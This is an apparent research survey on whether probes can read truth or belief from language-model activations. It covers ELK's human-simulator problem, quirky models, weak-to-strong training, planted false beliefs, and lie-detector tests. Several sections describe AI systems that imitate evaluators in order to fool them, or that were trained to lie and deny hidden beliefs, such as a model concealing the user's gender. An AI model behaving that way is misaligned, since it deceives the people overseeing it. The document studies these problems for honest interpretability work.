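Correct training labels don't solve the problem if people can label only the easy cases. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why with a story about an AI that guards a diamond. The AI predicts what a security camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose a plan whose predicted video looks good. A plan that puts a fake diamond in front of the camera would look good too. The AI must represent the fake in some sense, since it predicts the video correctly. The paper therefore aims to train a "reporter", which reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as "Is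 the diamond still in the room?" A truth probe is a very simple reporter.

People can supply training answers for scenes they fully understand. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that such training could produce:

- The **direct translator** finds where the AI represents the diamond and translates that into human terms.
- The **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

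Both reporters answer correctly when the diamond is plainly there or plainly gone. If a thief has replaced it with a convincing fake, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

Adding more labels of the same kind won't make training favor the direct translator over the human simulator. The two reporters give identical answers on every scene that people label correctly, so if all the labels are correct, they have the same training loss however many scenes there are. If people are fooled even once in the training data, the human simulator matches their mistake and gets a lower loss than the direct translator.

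A language model trained to predict human writing may well represent what people believe, so a linear probe could read that belief from the activations even though it is too simple to simulate a person by itself. Let t be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let b be +1 or −1 according to what people believe. Suppose the activation is (t, 2b), so the model represents belief twice as strongly as truth, and suppose t and b are always equal in the training data. Among the probes that separate the labels equally well, a penalty on large weights favours one with weights in the ratio 1 to 2, which gives a score proportional to t + 4b. When truth and belief differ, this probe's output matches belief. If the activation were (2t, b), it would match truth. The outcome depends on which of the two the model represents more strongly, however many training examples there are on which they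 agree.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved formal versions of both problems for AI systems that give the best possible answers according to their training feedback. If the evaluator makes mistakes that a system can learn to predict, every such system imitates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an imitator.

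In one of their examples, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect. A system trained on these labels could learn to predict either whether code is correct or whether the engineer would approve it. These predictions differ for code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. The second theorem applies only if training doesn't favour some systems over others that do equally well on the training data. Real training methods do favour some systems, as the penalty on large weights does in the (t, 2b) example, but not necessarily those that predict the truth.

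### Proposed remedies

Christiano and colleagues first look for better training data. One person could try to fool the others and then label what really happened. This would catch a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an extremely careful observer who checks for every trick a human could devise. AI assistants could teach people more about the world so they could label harder scenes. But training a network to make good predictions may be much easier than producing explanations people can follow, so the AI could still represent things that nobody can label. People could also adopt the AI's own way of describing the world, but that description might not contain anything they recognise as a diamond.

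The other approach is to keep the same data and penalise features that a human simulator is likely to have:

| Penalise a reporter for | Reason it might work | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Being complex | A simulator needs a model of a whole person, while a translator needs only a dictionary between concepts | If the AI is large enough, the dictionary may be bigger than the model of a person |
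| Using a lot of computation | A translator can reuse conclusions the AI has already reached | The training scenes may be easy for a person to interpret, so simulating the person is cheap |
| Relying on late steps in the AI's computation | The AI works out what happens to the diamond before it produces the video | The AI may realise that nobody would notice a theft before it works out whether one occurs |
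| Working with many different AIs | A dictionary fits only one AI, while a simulator needs only the video | A simulator could recognise its own AI and deliberately fail with all others |
| Giving inconsistent answers | A simulator may report obvious tampering but miss it in a nearly identical scene where it is hidden | A reporter could learn to pass the consistency checks |

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A human simulator could earn this reward by using the AI's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would consider possible.

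To deal with mistakes in the labels themselves, Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising an answer only when people are confident that an alternative is better, and using a second AI to point out where a person may be wrong. They would also recheck or discard the few examples with the most influence on the reporter. If a reporter needs 10,000 training examples, they expect it to tolerate only an error rate well below one in 10,000.

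"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" rejects a remedy if it could plausibly fail in even one imagined case. Its counterexamples therefore show that no remedy it considers is guaranteed to work, but they don't show that ordinary probes usually become human simulators.

### Probes on models trained to make mistakes

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested what happens when a model's answers differ from the truth. They trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. In a task about capitals, it treats the largest city in each region as the capital. Training each of eight base models separately on 12 datasets produced 96 "quirky"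 models.

In the hardest test, Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, where her answers were true. They then applied the probes to the hardest quarter of Bob's. A probe that had learned to identify the truth would still be right, while one that had learned to predict the model's output would repeat Bob's mistakes.

They compared each probe with a "floor" and a "ceiling". The floor was the score of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling was the score of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. Both used the last layer. The share of the gap recovered was

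(probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor averaged an AUROC of 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best method, logistic regression on pairs of opposite answers, scored 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap. When the questions were not restricted by difficulty, the best method recovered 89%.

| Probe | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions, without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on answer pairs | 75% | – |
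| Difference of means on answer pairs | 72% | – |
| Logistic regression on the question alone | 68% | – |
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| PCA on answer pairs | 54% | 36% |

CCS and PCA don't need labels, so they can also train on Bob's hard questions. Doing so made both methods much worse.

Even this ceiling isn't a strict limit, because the tested probes used earlier layers and could in principle exceed it. The percentages also become meaningless when the floor and ceiling are close. On a dataset about book authors, both had an AUROC of 0.64, and the reported recovery ranged from −2,380% to 538%.

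A probe trained on correct labels in Bob's own prompts had an AUROC of about 0.86, almost the same as the ceiling. The truth was therefore nearly as easy to read when the model was giving wrong answers as when it was giving right ones. Probes trained on Alice's questions usually followed the truth in the middle layers, but in later layers they sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer at which a probe did almost as well on its own kind of data as at the best layer.

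This is good evidence that a probe trained where two readouts agree can pick the right one, but the case is favourable. Every training label for the probes was correct, and the models had just been trained to give the right answers for Alice. Bob's mistakes followed simple rules and were clearly marked by his name. People's mistakes are more varied, and a language model's training data will include many of them presented as true.

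### Weak teachers and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied faulty training labels in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They used a small language model in place of fallible people and trained a much more capable model on the small model's labels. The more capable model usually became more accurate than the small one.

Their "ceiling" was the stronger model's score after training on correct labels. If the weak teacher scored 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%, the student would have recovered three quarters of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. Mallen and colleagues loosely based their own measure on this one. But training the whole model changes its activations, so this ceiling isn't a limit on what a probe could read from the original model. Like a probe's score, it also depends on the number of labels and the training method.

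A student can outperform its teacher when the teacher's errors are partly random, for the reason given earlier, or when they are hard to learn. Mallen and colleagues saw signs that hard-to-learn errors help. Their models had trouble learning Bob's mistakes about capitals, and a probe trained on his answers still had an AUROC of 0.89 for the correct ones. Part of that score is probably due to the largest city often being the capital. Human misconceptions might be easier for a strong model to learn than a small model's errors, so results with weak models as teachers may overstate how well a student can do with human labels.

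### Labels from the model itself

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, replaced the weak teacher with the model's own judgement. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels in which each one is easy for the model to predict from all the others. It scores a set of labels as

α × (sum of the log-probabilities of each label given the others) − number of contradictions

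where α sets the balance between the two parts. A contradiction might be two different answers to one maths problem that both have the label "true". The second part rules out trivial solutions, such as labelling everything "true". The search works like this:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most likely, given the labels so far.
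3. Change labels where necessary to remove contradictions.
4. Keep the new labels if the score rises. Sometimes keep them even if it falls, especially early in the search.
5. Repeat, returning to earlier examples so that the method can correct its mistakes.

Wen and colleagues then trained Llama 3 models on the finished labels and compared the results with those from training on other labels. They also trained CCS probes on the models' activations. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

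| Task | Correct labels | Human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions (GSM8K) | 78.1 | – | 75.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | – | 81.9 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Choosing the better response (Alpaca) | – | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 53.0 |
| Identifying an author's gender | 80.5 | – | 77.0 | 79.7 | – |

On the three tasks with correct labels, ICM scored within about one point of training on those labels. On Alpaca, it beat training on human labels by 2.5 points. But the Alpaca test labels also came from people. Each test label was the majority vote of four people, while each training label came from one person. ICM may have scored higher because single human labels contain more random errors than a majority vote does. If all the labellers shared a bias, answers that matched the bias would be scored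 as correct. Some of the "correct" maths labels also depended on another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which checked the steps of each solution.

The gender task gives clearer evidence against treating human labels as a limit, because the bloggers had stated their own gender. Five people guessed which of two blog posts a man had written and were right 60% of the time on the test examples. Their labels were only 53.8% accurate on the examples used to prompt the model. Prompting with those labels gave accuracy well below the roughly 80% that ICM reached, so the model could already do something that people could not teach it with their own labels.

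Wen and colleagues also checked whether the models were insensitive to label errors. They took a set of correct labels and flipped some at random until the set was only as accurate as the ICM labels. Prompting with the ICM labels always worked substantially better, so two sets of labels with the same error rate can give different results. They suspect that ICM labels work better because they fit the model's own understanding of the task. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers the related explanation that a model can overfit a limited set of labels and that a preference for coherent answers counteracts this.

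ICM finds only concepts that are already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing because the task contained no information about this preference. A few correct labels could have revealed it.

The tests with political statements showed that truth isn't always the most prominent concept either. In the same work, Canavan and colleagues asked models whether online comments, which also varied in toxicity, were sexually explicit. For every label-free or easy-to-hard method except one, the answers matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. The exception was a prompting method that, like ICM, builds on the model's own labels. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures would go unnoticed in practice, because people use these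 methods where they have no correct labels to check against.

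## Does a successful probe show what the model believes?

Even perfect labels describe the world rather than the model. When researchers train a probe on them, its loss falls as its output moves closer to the correct answer, whether or not the model believes that answer. Because models make mistakes, a probe for truth and a probe for belief have different targets.

### When truth and belief differ

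Suppose a researcher somehow knew which of 200 statements a model believes:

| | Believed | Not believed |
|---|---|---|
| True | 90 | 10 |
| False | 20 | 80 |

A perfect belief detector would pick out the 110 statements in the first column. It would match the correct labels on 90 + 80 = 170 statements, or 85%. A probe that matched every label would be wrong about the model's beliefs in the other 30 cases. If a model makes mistakes, a perfect score on truth is therefore evidence against the probe being a belief detector.

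Those cases matter when someone uses the probe to check for lies. If the model repeats the 20 false statements it believes, the probe flags them all as lies, even though they are honest mistakes.

If the model's beliefs are right about a share m of the statements and the probe is right about a share a, the two must disagree on at least |a − m| of the statements. For example, if m is 85%, a probe with 95% accuracy must disagree with the model's beliefs on at least 10% of the statements. In practice, nobody can calculate m without already having a way to read the model's beliefs.

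A probe can be more accurate than the beliefs of the model it reads. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, illustrate this with a stock forecaster who gets all his tips from an uncle who is always wrong, and reverses them. His forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they are the opposite of what the uncle thinks. Similarly, if a model is consistently wrong about some topic, a probe can learn to reverse the model's answers there. A probe output of 0.7 also doesn't mean that the model is 70% sure, because training penalises the probe, not the model, for poor probabilities.

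### Implanting false beliefs

Researchers can fill the "false but believed" cell on purpose. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated a false claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They then tested how deep the belief went in three ways:

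- **Generality:** Does the model rely on the claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget?
- **Robustness:** Does it stand by the claim when another model argues against it, or when the prompt warns that its training included something false?
- **Internal representation:** Do linear probes find that the claim looks like genuine knowledge in the activations?

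Plausible false claims often passed all three tests. A truth probe that labels such a claim true may correctly reflect what the model believes, even though the claim is false. Models were easier to argue out of claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as an inverse-cube law of gravity, and these claims remained distinguishable in the activations. The model trained on the gravity claim used it to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it. This makes it hard to classify the claim as simply believed or not believed.

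Slocum and colleagues also tried persuasive prompts instead of training. The model used the false claim in many tasks but often gave it up under pressure, and its activations still differed from those for genuine knowledge.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single model to accept any claim that appears in a special part of its prompt. They say that a model believes a fact when it behaves as if it does, and they count a response as belief only if it relies on the claim without citing the prompt as the source. On simple questions about claims that weren't in the training data, Qwen3-8B did this 9% of the time before training and 86% of the time after training on documents about 10,000 other claims.

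The trained model's behaviour could be an act, so the researchers also used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle of the network into the words they point towards. Words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared often when the original model read a false claim, but when the trained model read one, they appeared about as rarely as they did for a true claim. This is some evidence against an act, although a model could register a falsehood without activating any of those words.

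A further round of training rewarded the model for relying on the claims without mentioning the prompt. This raised the measured belief rate on several tests, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that it also made the measure less trustworthy. The model may have come to believe the claims more deeply, or it may only have learned not to mention where they came from.

### Four criteria for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for whether a representation in a language model counts as a belief. Each can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and the better a representation meets them, the more belief-like it is.

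**Accuracy** means that the representation should mostly match the truth on questions the model has every reason to get right. Similarly, a person learning an unknown language starts by assuming that its speakers are right about whether it is raining, not about monetary policy. A representation that was wrong even about simple things couldn't help explain why the model performs so well.

**Coherence** requires the representation to be consistent with logic and meaning. If it gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.95, then "Paris is not in France" should get about 0.05. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same probability. The same probe should work on combined statements, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".

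**Uniformity** means that one way of decoding the representation should work across subjects. If the direction for "true" in statements about cities meant "false" in statements about numbers, a researcher would need a separate decoding method for each topic, and would have none for topics without labels. Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as a practical requirement. A model could keep track of the truth differently in different subjects, but people would then find it hard to read. Marks and Tegmark found some evidence against uniformity, since the truth direction seemed to differ between plain and negated statements about cities. Ying and colleagues' probes transferred well between five kinds of truth but not to lies, which suggests that uniformity holds only in part.

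**Use** requires the model's output to depend on the representation. Suppose a user going out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If a researcher pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and the model then recommends the newspaper instead of the umbrella, that is evidence of use.

A probe's test score measures only its accuracy on statements that people can label with confidence. On such statements, truth coincides with many other properties, including two that Levinstein and Herrmann list, "true and commonly believed" and "true and easily verified online." A probe for any of these properties would also score well. It would differ from a probe for truth only on contested or obscure claims, which are the ones researchers most want to ask about.

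A probe's coherence doesn't show that it tracks truth. Let A be the claim that a statement is both true and commonly believed. The probabilities of A and not-A add up to one, as they do for any claim, so a probe that tracked A could be perfectly coherent.

### Probes that fail on "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann tested coherence using negation, the simplest logical operation. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's supervised probe, a small neural network that had learned to separate true statements from false on subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements. They trained it on activations from LLaMA 30B, leaving out scientific facts, then tested it on those facts and their negations. They also trained a second set of probes, adding the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the best of ten probes.

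| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after training on other negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
| Fourth from last | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| Eighth from last | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |

About half of the negated statements were true, so the scores in the middle column are worse than guessing. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18%, so these probes were only partly misled by negation. The extra training helped less than one might expect, given that the second set of probes had seen every fact in its positive form. Results were similar for statements about companies, with 57% to 63% accuracy on negations after the extra training.

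CCS did no better. It reached a very low loss on pairs of statements and their negations, but its accuracy was between 50% and 57%. In the last layer, it gave the positive statements an average score of 0.97 and the negated ones 0.04, regardless of which were true, because it had learned to detect the word "not". Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of each group to prevent this, but here the correction wasn't enough.

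One possible explanation is that models store more than one signal related to truth. Let t be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let p be +1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. Suppose the activation is (t, 2tp). In training data without negations, both numbers carry the same information, and a probe trained with a penalty on large weights learns the score t + 4tp. On negated statements, this score equals −3t, so the probe misclassifies all of them. Training on both kinds of statement would let the probe find the first number and ignore the second.

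Bürger and colleagues took roughly this approach in *Truth is universal*. Their classifier treats truth and negation as separate directions, and it was 94% accurate on simple statements. The failure with negation therefore came from those particular probes and their training data, and didn't prove that the model lacked a usable signal. But the fix depended on someone thinking of negation, and other properties that coincide with truth will be harder to notice.

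### Whose opinion does the probe read?

A language model also has to represent other people's opinions to predict their words. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) showed that methods that don't use labels can detect one of these opinions instead of the truth.

They started with a short proof about CCS. Let h assign 0 or 1 to each question in any way at all, and suppose a probe outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The consistency loss is

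[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

and the confidence loss is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is always zero. Any yes/no property of the questions can therefore satisfy CCS perfectly. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can compute every such property, or that training would find it. That depends on which properties are prominent in the activations.

The experiments made an irrelevant property prominent in prompts that asked whether a film review was positive or negative. When "Banana" or "Shed" was added at random to the end of each prompt, CCS often learned to tell the two words apart, and its accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. In a more realistic version, each prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews and gave her opinion, chosen at random. CCS, PCA and a clustering method all predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did poorly on the reviews themselves. These results are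 for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. An instruction-tuned model showed an equally clear effect only when the prompt expressed Alice's opinion much more insistently.

In a third experiment, the prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic and always mislabeling those about companies because she dislikes capitalism. It did not include her opinion about the text being tested. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, although they differed from the others only in their random starting weights. PCA and clustering mostly gave the correct topic.

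Farquhar and colleagues point out that the film-review result has a simpler explanation. The probe may have detected only whether Alice's "positive" or "negative" matched the word at the end of the prompt. If so, the experiment doesn't show that the model represents Alice's beliefs, but the warning about label-free methods still applies.

Logistic regression, a supervised probe, worked well in all these experiments, but only because it had the correct labels. If the researchers had labelled the same activations with Alice's opinions, the probe would very probably have learned those instead, since methods without labels could already read them. That wouldn't show that the model shares Alice's opinion of every film, and high accuracy on correct labels doesn't show that the model believes the correct answers either. In both cases, high accuracy shows only that the activations distinguish the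 examples in the way the labels do.

Training a probe for belief requires labels for what the model believes, and Farquhar and colleagues note that there is no well-defined procedure for obtaining them. Researchers can come closer by training only on facts the model appears to know, but they usually judge this by whether it answers correctly.

### True, false or neither

A yes/no probe also has no output for claims on which the model has no opinion. The "not believed" column above combines claims the model rejects with claims it has never considered. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, built a linear probe with a third answer, "neither", for statements where the model's knowledge supports neither the claim nor its denial.

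They invented names to get examples. "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" mentions two places that don't exist, so no model can have learned whether it is true. They made similar statements about medicines and word meanings, combined them with true and false statements about real things, and tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

Their method, sAwMIL, also drops the assumption that the last token carries the signal. It works as follows:

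1. Treat each statement as a bag of token activations with one label for the whole bag.
2. Train a linear classifier to find the tokens that best distinguish, for example, true statements from all others.
3. Mark the highest-scoring tokens as carrying the signal, but only if they come from the part that settles the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia".
4. Train a final linear classifier on the individual tokens with these new marks.
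5. Do the same for "false" and "neither", and combine the three scores into probabilities.

Ordinary two-way probes often classified the invented statements as true or false with high confidence. sAwMIL separated the three groups better and transferred better to other subjects. A simpler three-way probe was about as accurate on the last token but lost accuracy when applied to whole sentences.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that truth and falsehood aren't opposites inside these models. They measured whether the directions for "true" and "false" lie on a single line, using a score that is 1 if they do and 2 if they are fully independent and equally strong. For sAwMIL the score was 1.93. But the "true" classifier had to reject the invented statements as well as the false ones. If made-up names move the activations off the line between true and false, that requirement alone would keep the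 two directions from being opposites. The third signal might also be marking unfamiliar words rather than a lack of opinion. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad themselves say that their invented statements need further validation, and suggest natural examples such as events after a model's training.

Unfamiliar claims also differ from contested ones. A model may know a lot about whether humans have free will and still have no settled view, and claims about invented cities can't show how it would represent that lack of a view. Canavan and colleagues came closer by testing political opinions. Their supervised probe gave these opinions middling scores, but only because its labels trained it to do so.

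sAwMIL reports its uncertainty through conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of possible labels instead of one. The set contains the correct label with a chosen probability, say 90%, as long as new statements resemble those used for calibration. This guarantee concerns the human label. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad themselves argue that such labels can differ from what a model knows. If a model has never come across the city of Bissau, "Bissau is in Congo" is false for the researcher and "neither" for the model, and a set containing only "false" would still count as correct.

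### Truth directions that flip during a conversation

People's beliefs are fairly stable from one minute to the next. Herrmann and Levinstein considered adding stability over time to their criteria but left the question open. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) have since shown how unstable a truth direction can be.

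The probes were regularised logistic regressions trained on the activations of Gemma 3 27B while it processed the answer "Yes" or "No" to simple factual questions. Whether a probe still worked later in a conversation was measured by its score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one, summed over all questions. A negative total means that the probe rates the wrong answers as more factual on average.

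Lampinen and colleagues first told the model that it was opposite day. After a few exchanges, the total turned negative. The model's accuracy on general questions fell from 99% to 12%, so the probe may have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which had matched the truth until then. They therefore added opposite-day prompts to the training data, so that the probe had to find a direction that also worked on those prompts.

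Even the improved direction flipped in longer conversations. The researchers replayed existing scripts as though Gemma had written the model's side. In one, the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. In another, it discusses its own consciousness. Scores for general facts stayed roughly the same, while scores for questions about the conversation's topic reversed. Gemma's answers changed too, and its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to zero. The consciousness case is harder to interpret because its "factual" answers include a denial that the model has experiences, which is a disputed claim.

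If the model had really changed its mind about chakras, a good belief detector should have flipped too. But Lampinen and colleagues prefer to describe the model as playing a role, and two of their experiments support this. When a script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the scores swung with each speaker, which would be strange if they tracked a belief. The scores changed much less when the model's earlier message was openly a science-fiction story on a similar theme, so the content alone was not enough without the model having spoken as if it meant it.

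Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, and the effect was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter model and almost absent in a 4-billion-parameter one. Still, one clear reversal is enough to show that a supervised probe's high score on isolated questions doesn't guarantee that the same direction will track truth, or anything else that stays fixed, 20 messages later.

### Erasing a property

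None of the tests so far shows that the model uses the information a probe finds. Researchers could test this in Othello-GPT by editing the board state represented in the activations and checking whether the predicted moves changed to match. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced a more general test, which removes a property from the activations and measures how much worse the model performs.

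To erase a single direction w from an activation vector h, subtract the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − [(h · w) / (w · w)] w

A probe with weights w then gets the same score for every example. But other directions may carry the same information, so the method repeats the step:

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Erase the directions it uses.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and erase its directions too.
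4. Stop when a new probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.
5. Pass the altered activations to the rest of the model and measure its performance.

Erasing hundreds of directions could damage a model regardless of what those directions represent, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. They did both on the last layer of BERT, where the model predicted about 94% of words correctly before any erasure.

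| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions erased | Word accuracy after erasure | After erasing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

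A linear probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word started a phrase, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common answer. Yet erasing this information slightly raised word accuracy, so the model's final step didn't depend on it, even though it was easy to decode.

Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy was uncorrelated with importance. The rank correlation across the six properties was only about 0.09 in magnitude. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing grammatical relations meant erasing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Erasing that many ruins the model almost regardless of which ones they are, so most of the apparent importance of grammatical relations comes from the amount erased. If importance is measured as the extra damage compared with random erasure, the figures in the table give a correlation of about 0.58. With only six properties, neither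 correlation is reliable. The phrase results are better evidence that a high probe score doesn't imply use, because one property that is decodable but unused is enough to show it.

Even this conclusion depends on whether BERT can see the word it has to predict, as it could in the test above. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, erasing information about where phrases start or end lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, somewhat more than random erasure did. The information also mattered more in the middle layers.

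Erasure can understate or overstate how much a model uses a property. It removes only what a linear probe can read, and later layers can rebuild the property from what is left. After Elazar and colleagues erased parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. A truth direction could likewise seem unimportant because the model has another copy of the information. Erasing "truth" might also erase "commonly believed", and then we couldn't tell from the damage which one the model had used. Elazar and colleagues checked for this side effect by giving the correct property back to the model as an extra input and retraining its last step. Performance recovered for most properties but not fully for grammatical relations, so erasing those relations had removed something else as well.

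### Pushing activations towards "true"

Researchers can also add a truth direction instead of erasing it, as Marks and Tegmark did with LLaMA-2.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added a control. They stopped each statement just before the word that settles it, as in "The city of Riga is in", and moved the activation towards or away from "true". They then compared the effect on the correct ending with the effect on a random ending of the same length. Suppose the push towards "true" raises the log-probability of "Latvia" by 0.5 and the push away lowers it by 0.4, while the random ending changes by only 0.1 in each direction. The effect specific to truth is then

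(0.5 + 0.4) − (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.7

Without the control, a push that simply made the model more confident about every word could pass for an effect of truth.

Steering along the sAwMIL direction had an average effect of 0.44 standard deviations of the unexplained variation across 48 combinations of model and dataset. The average was 0.41 for the method of Bürger and colleagues and 0.16 for difference of means. The method of Bürger and colleagues steered nearly as well as sAwMIL, although it classified statements less well. Its classification score was lower partly because the test included a "neither" category, which the method wasn't designed to recognise.

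Difference of means was the most effective method in Marks and Tegmark's experiment but the least effective in Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's. The two experiments used different models and different tasks. Marks and Tegmark asked the model to judge a finished statement, while Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad looked at how the model would finish one. A direction can matter for one task and not the other, so the claim that "the model uses this direction" is incomplete without a task. The effect can even reverse during a conversation. In a further experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, the same intervention sometimes had opposite effects at different points.

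Even if pushing a model's activations along a probe's direction changes its output as expected, that doesn't prove the direction represents belief. The direction might control only what the model is willing to assert. Sutter and colleagues found that tests with very flexible maps can succeed even on random networks, although this is much less likely with a single fixed direction. Changing a belief also has no simple, fixed effect on behaviour. If a researcher changes "people" from plural to singular inside a model, the next verb should change from "are" to "is". But the expected effect of changing a belief depends on what the model is trying to do because, as Herrmann and Levinstein observe, true beliefs help an honest model to inform and a dishonest one to deceive.

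### Testing a lie detector

Testing a lie detector requires examples of lies, and therefore knowledge of what the model believes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might be lying, but it might also have come to believe the claim or have learned the sentence as a reflex. Cooney et al. examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

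They then trained 13 models of their own that reveal beliefs in their written reasoning. One of them believes the user is a woman. When it translates "I went to the bakery" into French, it mentions her gender in its reasoning and chooses the feminine verb form. When asked directly, it denies having any information about the user's gender.

Two kinds of activation probe and a classifier based on output probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 (0.5 is chance) on models prompted to lie. On the 13 trained models, the same three methods scored between 0.50 and 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had chosen models whose reasoning revealed that they were lying.

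Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular. Verifying that a model holds a hidden belief already requires detecting the lie, so researchers can build tests only from lies that some method can expose. A probe might do better or worse on a model that hides its beliefs from every known method, and researchers can't learn which from these tests. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though moderate accuracy could still be useful alongside other evidence.

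### Should anyone call these states beliefs?

Some critics think it is a mistake to look for beliefs in a language model at all. Levinstein and Herrmann discuss two well-known versions of this view. Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a language model is a "stochastic parrot" that stitches together sequences of words without reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a basic language model only predicts which words follow which. In his view, it may contain knowledge as an encyclopedia does, but nobody thinks an encyclopedia literally believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda.

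Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this argument confuses a system's goal with its way of reaching it. An investor may care only about profit and still need beliefs about companies to make money. Evolution selected for reproduction, and people ended up with many true beliefs because these were useful. Keeping track of what is true could likewise be useful for predicting text. The reply defeats the claim that prediction rules out belief, but it doesn't show that any model has beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann also accept that forming beliefs isn't useful in some environments, so they regard whether a model has them as a largely empirical question.

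Another objection is that a belief may not require any particular internal representation. Many philosophers hold that a belief is a pattern in what someone does. On their view, a model could believe something even if no linear probe could find a direction for it. But behaviour is harder to use as evidence with a language model than with a person. Economists can find out which of two events a person thinks more likely by letting the person choose which one pays them a dollar if it happens. A language model can't receive the dollar and may not want it. Herrmann and Levinstein add that a model's behaviour consists only of text, and recommend looking inside the model instead. The tests of Slocum and colleagues suggest that behaviour can still be informative, since a model that writes an oven's software around 450 °F has done more than repeat a sentence.

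The work on shifting conversations, which Shanahan also co-wrote, raises a separate possibility that a belief belongs to a character the model is playing and not to the model. The chakra conversation fits this description, and so does a model that gives Alice's answers. But the model must draw on something to play a well-informed character well, and the stable scores for general facts may reflect it.

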